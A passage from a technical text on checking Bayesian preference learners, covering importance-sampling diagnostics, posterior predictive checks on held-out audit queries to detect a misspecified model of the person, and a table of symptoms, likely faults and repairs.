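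Where it does apply, a learner can use it to decide when to do more computation. *Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (2024) reweights the draws from a fast neural approximation by the smoothed ratios and accepts the result if k̂ is at most 0.7. Otherwise, it passes the data set to the next step. A preference learner could run the same check before each query and use the reweighted draws to calculate expected information gain. The papers that introduced these two diagnostics developed them for general Bayesian computation and did not test how well they predict the quality of query selection.

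### Is the model of the person wrong?

Simulated users answer exactly as the learner's model assumes, so simulation-based calibration cannot reveal misspecification, as Modrák and colleagues point out. They recommend combining it with posterior predictive checks, in which an engineer draws reward models from the posterior, simulates answers from each, and compares the simulated and real answers on some feature. Säilynoja and colleagues warn that the check can be too lenient when the same data are used for both fitting and checking. An audit set avoids this problem because the model has never trained on it.

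Whether an audit catches the error depends on which feature it checks. In the two-context example, the learner stuck at a weight of 0.78 predicts that people will choose the longer reply 68 per cent of the time. In an audit set with 100 queries from each context, they choose it about half the time, a gap of nearly six standard errors. A learner with a weight of zero predicts 50 per cent and passes, and only checking each context separately would expose its error.

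Queries that are useless for learning, such as the even gamble for $10, can be excellent for this check. If the person accepts the gamble 31 per cent of the time instead of the predicted 50, the gap reaches two standard errors after about 28 answers, and no adjustment of α can explain it. One can also check how often people contradict themselves on a repeated query and how often they reject an option with a much higher score.

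A failed check does not prove misspecification, because an overconfident posterior also makes bad predictions. A failure is stronger evidence of misspecification if the same inference method has passed the check with simulated users.

| Symptom | Likely fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Answers are more surprising than predicted on both selected and audit queries | Overconfident posterior or overfitting | More accurate inference, refitting on all answers |
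| The surprise test passes on selected queries but fails on audit queries | Neglected queries or a feedback loop | Forced exploration, R-IDeA, a missing feature added to the model |
| Simulated users give a ∪ of similar depth for every score gap | Error of scale | Retuned stopping threshold |
| Simulated users give a ∪ for some score gaps and a ∩ for others, or a long sampling run ranks the queries differently | Error of shape | An approximation that keeps correlations |
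| k̂ is above 0.7 | Approximation too narrow in some direction | A slower sampler |
| Estimated uncertainty barely predicts errors, or joint predictions are poor | Ensemble members too similar | Separately pretrained models |
| Simulated users reveal no fault, but predictive checks on the audit set fail | Misspecification | A richer model of the person, with more assumed noise as a stopgap |
| Average loss on selected queries differs from the audit loss, and the other tests pass | Active learning bias | LURE |
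| Active selection does no better than random, and the other tests pass | Unsuitable selection rule, redundant batches or a uniform pool | Expected information gain, a diversity term, or random selection |
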